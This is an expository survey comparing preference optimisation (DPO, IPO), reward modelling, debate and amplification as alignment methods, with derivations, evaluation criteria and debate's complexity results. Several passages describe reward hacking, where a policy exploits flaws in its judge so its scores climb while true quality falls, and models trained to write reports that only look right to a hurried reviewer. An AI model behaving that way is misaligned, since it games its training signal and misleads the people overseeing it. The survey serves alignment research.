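# Preference optimisation, reward modelling, debate and amplification compared as alignment methods

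## The four methods and what a comparison must measure

Preference optimisation, reward modelling, debate and amplification are four methods of AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Developers routinely use preference optimisation and reward modelling to train the language models behind chat assistants. The ideas behind debate and amplification are nearly as old, but most of what researchers know about them comes from theory and controlled experiments.

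All four methods respond to the same problem. Training pushes a model towards whatever some signal marks as better, so somebody has to supply that signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the signal can come from. A short program can determine who won a game of Go. Nobody can write a program that recognises good driving, but a person can watch and judge it. Other tasks, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy, are too hard for one person to do alone or to judge by looking at an attempt. Their results might take years to appear, which is far too slow for training.

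When people can judge a result, judging it is usually less work than producing it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explicitly assume that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They admit exceptions. For example, checking a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, though checking becomes easier than answering if the system must also explain its answer.

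### One report, four ways of training

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write a hundred-page report on whether quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds by central banks, works. The example comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The judge is the human or model whose verdict supplies the training signal. Here the judge is an economist with one free afternoon, who can check perhaps a dozen of the report's several hundred claims.

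Under preference optimisation, the model writes two reports on the same question and the economist picks the better one. The developer collects many such pairs, on many questions, then adjusts the policy to make the preferred reports more probable and the rejected ones less so. These changes in probability are measured relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The developer trains only the policy. The standard form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived it by showing that the policy can serve as its own reward model. DPO makes larger adjustments when the policy ranks a pair incorrectly. The model doesn't need to write new reports during training, because DPO can use the pairs already collected.

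Reward modelling can start from the same pairs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score each report so that the difference between two scores predicts which report the economist would pick. The policy then writes new reports, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards reports that score well. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. The economist doesn't have to see most of the new reports, which saves a great deal of time but means that errors in the scores may go unnoticed.

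This loop is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. RLAIF also covers training in which an AI judge scores each response directly, with no separate reward model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes RLAIF as moving human oversight from labelling single examples to setting general rules.

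Neither method helps the economist catch an error on page 60. If one report gets a study wrong there and the economist doesn't notice, that report may win the comparison. With enough comparisons like that, either method will train a policy to write reports that look right to a hurried economist.

In debate, the economist reads an argument between two copies of the model, Alice and Bob. Each submits a report, most of which stays hidden from the economist. Alice quotes a table from page 60 of Bob's report and points out that the study behind it covers a different period. Bob replies, perhaps by quoting the study. They take turns up to a fixed limit, and then the economist names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses, and training updates both (they usually share one set of weights). Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie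 than to refute a lie". If that holds, Bob loses the game if the table on page 60 is bad. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask the model for its report.

Newer versions of debate give the two sides different jobs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to play both a generator, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model with fixed weights acts as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may also agree with the answer, which makes it more of a checker than an advocate.

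Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge unopposed, to test whether having an opponent helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has this structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy can be too easy a baseline for debate to beat. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes debate look better than it should. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose itself, which makes the comparison fairer.

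In amplification, the economist breaks the question into smaller ones instead of judging finished reports. These might include what happened to long-term interest rates after each round of purchases, and which studies separate the purchases from other news that week. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the economist combines their answers into an overall one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for this team of a human $H$ and several copies of a model $X$. The developer then trains $X$ to give the team's answer on its own, without splitting the question. The improved $X$ rejoins the team, which can now handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. At first $X$ answers at random, so the economist is in effect working alone. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how the economist splits questions and combines answers,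 and it takes over most of that work.

Recursive reward modelling combines features of amplification and reward modelling. Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to run experiments and write research papers. The developer first uses reward modelling to train helpers for narrower jobs, such as checking that the experiments were sound or that the result is new. A human then evaluates whole papers with the helpers' assistance, and the developer uses those evaluations to train the next reward model and agent. The checks have to cover every aspect of the paper, because the new agent may push any unassessed aspect in any direction.

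### Producing judgements and learning from them

Preference optimisation and reward modelling take judgements as given and turn them into a policy, while debate and amplification are meant to produce better judgements, or better answers to imitate, when the task is too hard for the judge. Both debate and amplification are forms of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that keeps working once the models reach and pass human level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places scalable oversight "one level up" from the choice of who labels the data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as attempts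 to improve the human training signal.

A developer can therefore combine the methods. When Irving and colleagues introduced debate, they proposed saving human time by having people judge only some debates, training a reward model on their verdicts, and using that model to judge the rest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used plain imitation in their amplification experiments, but expected that in many important applications the developer would learn a reward function from the amplified team and train the model to maximise it. Debate can also be combined with preference optimisation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters with a variant of DPO on a judge model's preferences.

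The division is imperfect, because every debate or amplification experiment that trains a model also uses a learning rule. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters by reinforcement learning, so comparing their result with the 2024 self-play study means comparing two learning rules as well as two debate formats. For the same reason, "DPO or debate?" is a badly formed question. To compare DPO with reward modelling, an experimenter should give both the same labels. To see what debate adds, the experimenter should keep the judge and the learning rule fixed and change only what the judge reads.

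### Origins

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. Three proposals for harder tasks followed in 2018, with debate in May, amplification in October and recursive reward modelling in November. Members of the 2017 team helped write all three. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote the one on recursive reward modelling. Irving and colleagues say that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. DPO came in 2023 from a Stanford group that included none of the earlier authors.

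The ideas also overlap. Christiano regards recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification, though he says the DeepMind group reached it mostly independently. Leike and colleagues also classify it as a form of amplification. Christiano does not count debate as one, but he expects either both debate and amplification to work or neither. If he is right, evidence about one is partly evidence about the other.

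### Four criteria

Flexibility is the range of tasks on which a method works. Preference optimisation and reward modelling require only that the judge can rank two attempts better than chance. Debate needs disputes that come down to something the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden. Amplification needs questions that can be split into easier ones, and a person who can see how to split them. One can test flexibility by counting the kinds of task on which a method beats its own baseline. But experimenters need known answers to score the results, so they favour mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and the weighing of competing values among the tasks that most need debate, and those have no answer key. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a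 hypothesis that their findings on code and logic carry over to fuzzier tasks.

A fair comparison gives each method an equal budget covering labels, compute and engineering, because saving on one often means spending more on another. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. An entire experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Comparing pairs of hundred-page reports would take vastly more. RLAIF removes most of the human labelling, but the developer has to write good principles and accept the labelling model's biases. DPO saves compute and engineering because there is no reward model to train and no sampling inside the training loop. Debate and amplification need extra model calls for every judgement. Leike and colleagues list economy among the aims of alignment research because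 developers have an incentive to build unaligned systems if aligned ones cost more to train or are less capable.

Robustness covers two kinds of error. The first is bad labels, which arise when judges slip or disagree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming a ten per cent chance that the human had answered at random. An experimenter can measure the effect by corrupting a known share of the labels and seeing how far the policy deteriorates. The second, reward hacking, is worse because training favours outputs that exploit errors in the training signal, so the policy's score keeps rising while true quality stagnates or falls. Kenton and colleagues make this measurable by tracking how well the judge's verdicts agree with the true answers as training proceeds. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.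 Raw accuracy would mislead here because a judge that approves everything scores well if most answers are correct. Elasky and colleagues note that wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas wrongly accepting a bad one reinforces flawed reasoning.

Scalability is whether accuracy holds as the policy outgrows the judge. Nobody can test this directly on systems that do not yet exist, so researchers build stand-ins. Bowman and colleagues use sandwiching, which takes a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model with whatever method is under test and without any expert help, and experts check the outcome only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) states the resulting measure as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. The other common stand-in puts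 a small model in the judge's chair and a larger one in training. On tasks with known answers, the experimenter can also train a copy of the policy on the answers themselves, which is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and use its accuracy as an upper reference line. With $a$ for accuracy, a method's share of the recoverable gap is then

$$\frac{a_{\text{method}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{RLVR}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

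If the baseline reaches 70 per cent, the method 75 and RLVR 80, the method has recovered half the gap.

Both stand-ins are imperfect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a small judge model may reason too poorly to follow an argument, which makes the training signal very noisy. It also discusses a third design, which hides information from an otherwise capable judge. This leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a real superhuman system might know more than its judge and also out-reason or out-persuade it.

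Robustness and scalability are easy to confuse, because a policy that has become more capable than its judge will also exploit more of the judge's mistakes. To separate them, an experiment can test robustness by training the same policy for longer against a fixed judge. Testing scalability requires several pairs of models, with a wider capability gap between policy and judge in each successive pair, because a single pair gives a result for only one gap size.

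## When theory says preference optimisation and reward modelling agree

Given the same labelled pairs, preference optimisation and reward modelling lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to derive DPO. But the conditions are strict, and when one fails, either method can produce the better policy.

### One derivation, two methods

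Both methods start with a model of how people choose. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the judge finds it. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns rewards into the probability that the judge prefers one response to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

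Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns by making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser, training minimises

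$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over labelled pairs. The loss is small when winners score well above losers.

Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

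Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy generates $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. Both averages are over responses that the policy generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the developer sets its weight, $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model.

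This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. After some rearranging, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The policy affects only the divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

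Take three responses with $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio, log(optimal/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal policy. C goes from the least likely to the most likely. B loses a little probability even though it beats A in 73 per cent of comparisons, because C gains so much. Halving $\beta$ would raise C's probability to 0.80.

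The log-ratios go up in steps of 1, exactly as the rewards do. To see why, solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example $\log Z$ is 1.03, and adding it to the last column gives back 0, 1 and 2. For a language model nobody can compute $Z$, which is a sum over every possible text. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only differences. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replaced the reward in $\mathcal{L}_R$ with the scaled log-ratio of a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$:

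$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with a policy in place of the reward model. Training starts with every log-ratio at zero, so each response in a pair is given a 50% chance of being preferred. With unlimited labels on A, B and C, training ends with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the same policy that reinforcement learning would find. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley-Terry reward matches some policy's scaled log-ratio up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

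For the two methods to agree on the best policy, the judge's choices must fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the labelled pairs must cover every response the policy might come to favour. The reward model must also be able to express the true reward, the policy must be able to express $\pi^*$, and training must find the optimum.

### Preferences that no scores can reproduce

Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank responses A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Pooled, the annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores can produce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one majority.

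Even preferences with a consistent ranking may not fit the model. If C beats B and B beats A, each 73 per cent of the time, the model implies that C beats A 88 per cent of the time. If C actually beats A only 73 per cent of the time, the best-fitting scores predict about 66 per cent for each of the first two pairs and 80 per cent for the third, which is wrong for all three.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this misfit into a quantity. Let $f(y_1,y_2)$ be the log-odds that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the log-odds come from differences in score, then for any three responses

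$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0.$$

The paper defines the triangle-curl as the average, over random triples, of the square of the left-hand side. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that a larger network can remove the error that comes from limited capacity but not the error that comes from the curl. Under additional boundedness assumptions, DPO's loss stays above the best achievable loss by an amount proportional to the curl. A standard reward model also predicts preferences from score differences, so cyclic preferences are a problem for both methods and give no reason to choose one over the other.

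Wills and colleagues also explain that DPO ranks a pair correctly when the policy has made the better response more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was in the reference model. If the reference model was 50 times more likely to write the worse response than the better one, and the policy is only 10 times more likely to, the pair counts as correct even though the policy will still usually write the worse response of the two.

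A different problem arises when the judge always prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The log-odds are then infinite, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so no finite gap minimises it. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting the winner with 99.9 per cent confidence requires changing the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about $10^{30}$ from its value under the reference model. $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but here it no longer does. Such pairs are common in practice because a dataset with one label per pair contains only unanimous verdicts.

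Azar and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. As Liu and colleagues set out, they maximise the average of $\Psi(P(y\succ y'\mid x))$ minus a KL penalty, where $y'$ is a competing response and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Setting $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. That function goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1. Azar and colleagues instead proposed $\Psi(q) = q$, which never exceeds 1. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has the loss

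$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $s_\theta$ is again the policy's scaled log-ratio. IPO targets a fixed gap of ½ and penalises larger gaps. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of ½ changes the relative probability by a factor of about 150. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with a simple choice among a few fixed options, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

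When annotators unanimously prefer one response in a pair, an explicit reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the ideal gap is infinite. But the developer can keep the scores finite by stopping training early or capping them, and the KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves. Developers can stop DPO early too, but how far the policy moves then depends mostly on the stopping time and little on $\beta$.

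### Responses missing from the data

Suppose the example has a fourth response, D. The reference model writes D once in a thousand samples, and no labelled pair contains it. DPO's loss depends only on the log-ratios of A, B and C. A policy could therefore put 90 per cent of its probability on D, divide the rest between A, B and C in the right proportions, and have the same loss as a policy that almost never writes D.

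With a reward model, D does affect the objective, because the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. At $\beta = 1$, the policy that favours D has a penalty of about 5.9, more than the reward of any response in the data. That policy would be optimal only if the reward model scored D at about 10, compared with 2 for C. The reward model might make an error that large because nobody labelled D, but capping its scores would prevent it.

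This helps to reconcile two theorems that seem to conflict. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that when reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions, both methods have the same set of optimal policies, however small or patchy the dataset. When the objective includes a reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum. Song and colleagues (2024) proved that the methods need different data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that methods like DPO need data covering everything that any candidate policy might write, while on-policy reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the optimal policy writes. In the example, the policy that favours D is among the optima for both methods, since the data permit any score for D. But reinforcement learning reaches that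 policy only if D gets an extreme score, while DPO has no penalty to keep it from getting there.

A real policy is a neural network, so training on A, B and C also changes the probability of D in ways that are hard to predict. Xu and colleagues (2024) support this concern about unseen responses with theory and experiments. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO can converge to a degenerate distribution, and recommends adding an explicit KL penalty. The penalty seems to be only part of the remedy, since Swamy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which DPO with such a penalty still performed worse than training with on-policy data.

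### Models too weak to express the answer

Suppose the labels are unlimited and fit the Bradley-Terry model, but one of the trained models lacks the capacity it needs. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method performs better in each case, judging every policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

To see how a weak policy can hurt DPO, change the rewards to 0, 1 and 10, keep $\beta = 1$, and suppose the policy can raise or lower B and C only together, in their original ratio of 3 to 2. A reward model learns the three rewards. B and C together are then worth 4.6 on average, and reinforcement learning puts 99 per cent of the probability on them. DPO has to use one number for both B's win rate against A, which is 73 per cent, and C's, which is almost 100. It settles on a compromise that leaves 16 per cent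 of the probability on A. C wins nearly every comparison with A whether its lead is 5 or 10, so the size of the lead barely affects DPO's loss. It makes a large difference to the average reward. (The reward model needs a great many labels to learn the lead, because A upsets C only about once in 22,000 comparisons.)

A weak reward model reverses the advantage. Go back to rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the reward model has to give B and C the same score. However capable the policy is, reinforcement learning then leaves B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. DPO reaches the correct 0.29 and 0.53. If the policy and the reward model have the same limitation, the two methods end up with the same flawed policy. Shi and colleagues prove the general results:

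| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimal policy | Result with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No, with the same limits | RLHF and DPO tie |
| No | No, with different limits | Either can win |

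They also consider online DPO, which draws new pairs from the policy as it trains. Online DPO can beat both other methods when the reward model and the policy have the same limits, but it isn't guaranteed to match RLHF when only the policy is weak. The first result assumes that the new pairs come with true human preferences, so online DPO gets labels exactly where the current policy needs them. In practice, a developer would have to pay for those labels or use a model's predictions instead.

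Of the two single weaknesses, Shi and colleagues expect a weak policy to be the more common, because the policy has more to learn. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step its probabilities have to reflect how well the response could turn out. For an unfinished response $u$, the quantity it must learn is

$$q^*(u) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid u)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

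an average over every way in which the reference model might complete $u$. Even a simple reward can make $q^*$ complicated. This would explain why small reward models often suffice. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Gopalan and colleagues (2026) also studied weak policies. As Wills and colleagues summarise the result, limits on the policy can stop DPO's implied rewards from matching the true reward even when every preference follows the Bradley-Terry model.

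Reward modelling may also have an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labelled pairs, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is of order $d/n$, because the policy has to learn $q^*$, which mixes the reward with the reference model and is no longer sparse.

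The practical gain may be small. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of features matter in real reward models. With 4,096 features, the width of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and 5 per cent of them relevant, $k\log d$ is about 1,700. That makes the error 2.4 times smaller, ignoring constants. The bound also assumes a method that searches over sets of $k$ features, which is rarely feasible. The guarantee for the efficient alternative is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ applies once $n$ reaches roughly $d^2$, where the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for the impractical method.

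Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with a dataset of safety preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weak, and worse when the reward model was weak. As they cut the number of labels from 9,000 to 1,000, the explicit reward model increasingly outperformed the one implied by DPO. These tests are small, but each changes only the factor being tested.

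*Beyond RLHF* reaches a similar conclusion about limited data but assumes that preferences reveal a target language model directly, with no underlying reward. It analyses how fast training approaches that target. An objective resembling RLHF gets a better guarantee than one resembling DPO, although both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The first objective resembles RLHF only loosely because it adds an entropy term, which favours varied responses. In a simulation, ordinary RLHF without that term failed to converge to the target.

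### Why a detour through a reward model can help

Swamy and colleagues found that training a reward model first worked better than optimising the policy directly on the preference labels, even after they had controlled for the obvious explanations. This is puzzling given the equivalence theorem, because a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the labels, and letting the policy generate new text adds no human judgements. The extra step should at best match direct optimisation.

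The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and used the same preference data. Both arms of the experiment used DPO, to rule out differences between learning algorithms. One arm trained on the human comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The second arm's summaries clearly won when GPT-4o judged them. A round of this training even improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO on the same labels.

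The team then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so extra samples don't seem to have helped simply by making the optimisation easier. A reward model trained only on the starting model's own summaries still improved the DPO policy, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from reward models training on more varied data. The penalty for departing from the starting policy was the same in both arms, so it couldn't explain the gap either.

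The remaining explanation is that a summary is easier to judge than to write. Training tends to find a simple reward model first, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Although a simple reward and its optimal policy in principle contain the same information, getting from the reward to the policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution directly from the labels.

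This account predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. They cut the task to two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, and the gain fell to about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary, and found no gain. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out. A lack of room for improvement might explain the first result but not the second, because further training with ordinary DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly. The account also fits the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones. Still, nearly all the evidence comes from one family of models and variations on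 one task.

### A policy makes a poor reward model

Every policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model, its scaled log-ratio, which can be used to rank responses. Swamy and colleagues found it less accurate than an explicit reward model even on held-out pairs from the same dataset. They attribute this to the policy having a harder task. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation. They prove that a policy can rank correct responses above incorrect ones while remaining almost unable to produce a correct one, because ranking depends only on changes relative to the reference model. If the probability of a correct answer rises from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, its log-ratio rises sharply, but the policy will still almost never produce it.

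Razin and colleagues' experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, against 98.0 for the explicit one, yet the policy behind it never generated a valid route. This counts against Swamy and colleagues' explanation of reward-model accuracy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why the trained policies differ could still be right.

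Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each kind of model handles the wording of responses. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Training that raises one response's score also raises the scores of responses with similar representations, which tend to have similar meanings. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of a reply, "Sure" can become less likely because the probabilities of all possible first words must sum to one. A reply that starts with "Sure" then loses reward even if it means the same thing.

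In one test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both were perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit model stayed perfect, while the implicit one was right only 2 per cent of the time. Tests on ordinary chat data, averaged over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave smaller differences:

| Test pairs, after training on chat data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
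|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows the opposite result, which the token theory does not explain. So an explicit reward model is the better choice for new wordings of familiar material, but perhaps not for unfamiliar subjects. Ranking accuracy is also not the same as the quality of the text a policy writes.

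### What experiments should find

With equal labels and equally capable models, the theory predicts that reward modelling will do better when responses are long and easy to judge, and that its advantage will shrink as responses get shorter. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage in conversations with many turns and in tasks where a model takes a series of actions.

A poor reward model should be enough to reverse the result. Shi and colleagues think this explains why DPO beat reinforcement learning in the original DPO experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and had only three passes through the data. A comparison that doesn't report the reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. These theorems also don't predict how far true quality falls as a policy exploits a flawed reward model, so experimenters have had to measure it.

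When both models can express the answer, more labels should narrow the gap, and unlimited labels should eliminate it. Swamy and colleagues varied the number of labels within their dataset, but the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points. They suggest the dataset was far too small to determine the best policy directly.

On-policy data should help DPO most when the original pairs leave out responses that the policy has begun to write. It should help less when the policy is too weak to express the answer. When preferences are cyclic, neither on-policy data nor a larger model should fix the problem, because DPO and reward modelling both reduce each response to a single score.

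An experimenter could also test the dispute over implicit reward models directly by giving DPO many paraphrases of each labelled response. If competition between tokens causes the gap between implicit and explicit reward models, the implicit one should catch up. If the gap exists because policies have more to learn, most of it should remain.

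## What theory guarantees for debate and amplification

The theorems about preference optimisation and reward modelling take the judge's preferences as given. Theorists of debate and amplification instead study how hard a question can be before a limited judge, helped by stronger models, stops getting the right answer. They have proved a good deal about debate, assuming that the judge is right about simple steps. The case for amplification rests more on argument than on proof.

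### What a limited judge can settle

To make the problem mathematical, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, $H$, that answers true or false. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For example, doubling the length might multiply the number of steps by eight. Searching every possible text would be far slower, because each extra letter would multiply the number of steps again.

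Working alone, $H$ can settle the questions in the complexity class P. If a model may propose an answer for $H$ to check, $H$ can settle the questions in NP. For example, finding the factors of a long number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Adding an opponent further extends the range of questions $H$ can judge. Alice now has to find an answer that survives every reply Bob could make, and each extra turn adds another layer of replies. In the formulas below, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

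| What the judge sees | Formula | Class | Matching form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question $q$ | $H(q)$ | P | Supervised learning |
| An answer $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP | Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts |
| An answer and a reply $y$ | $\exists x \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | Two-turn debate |
| Many alternating turns | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | Full debate |

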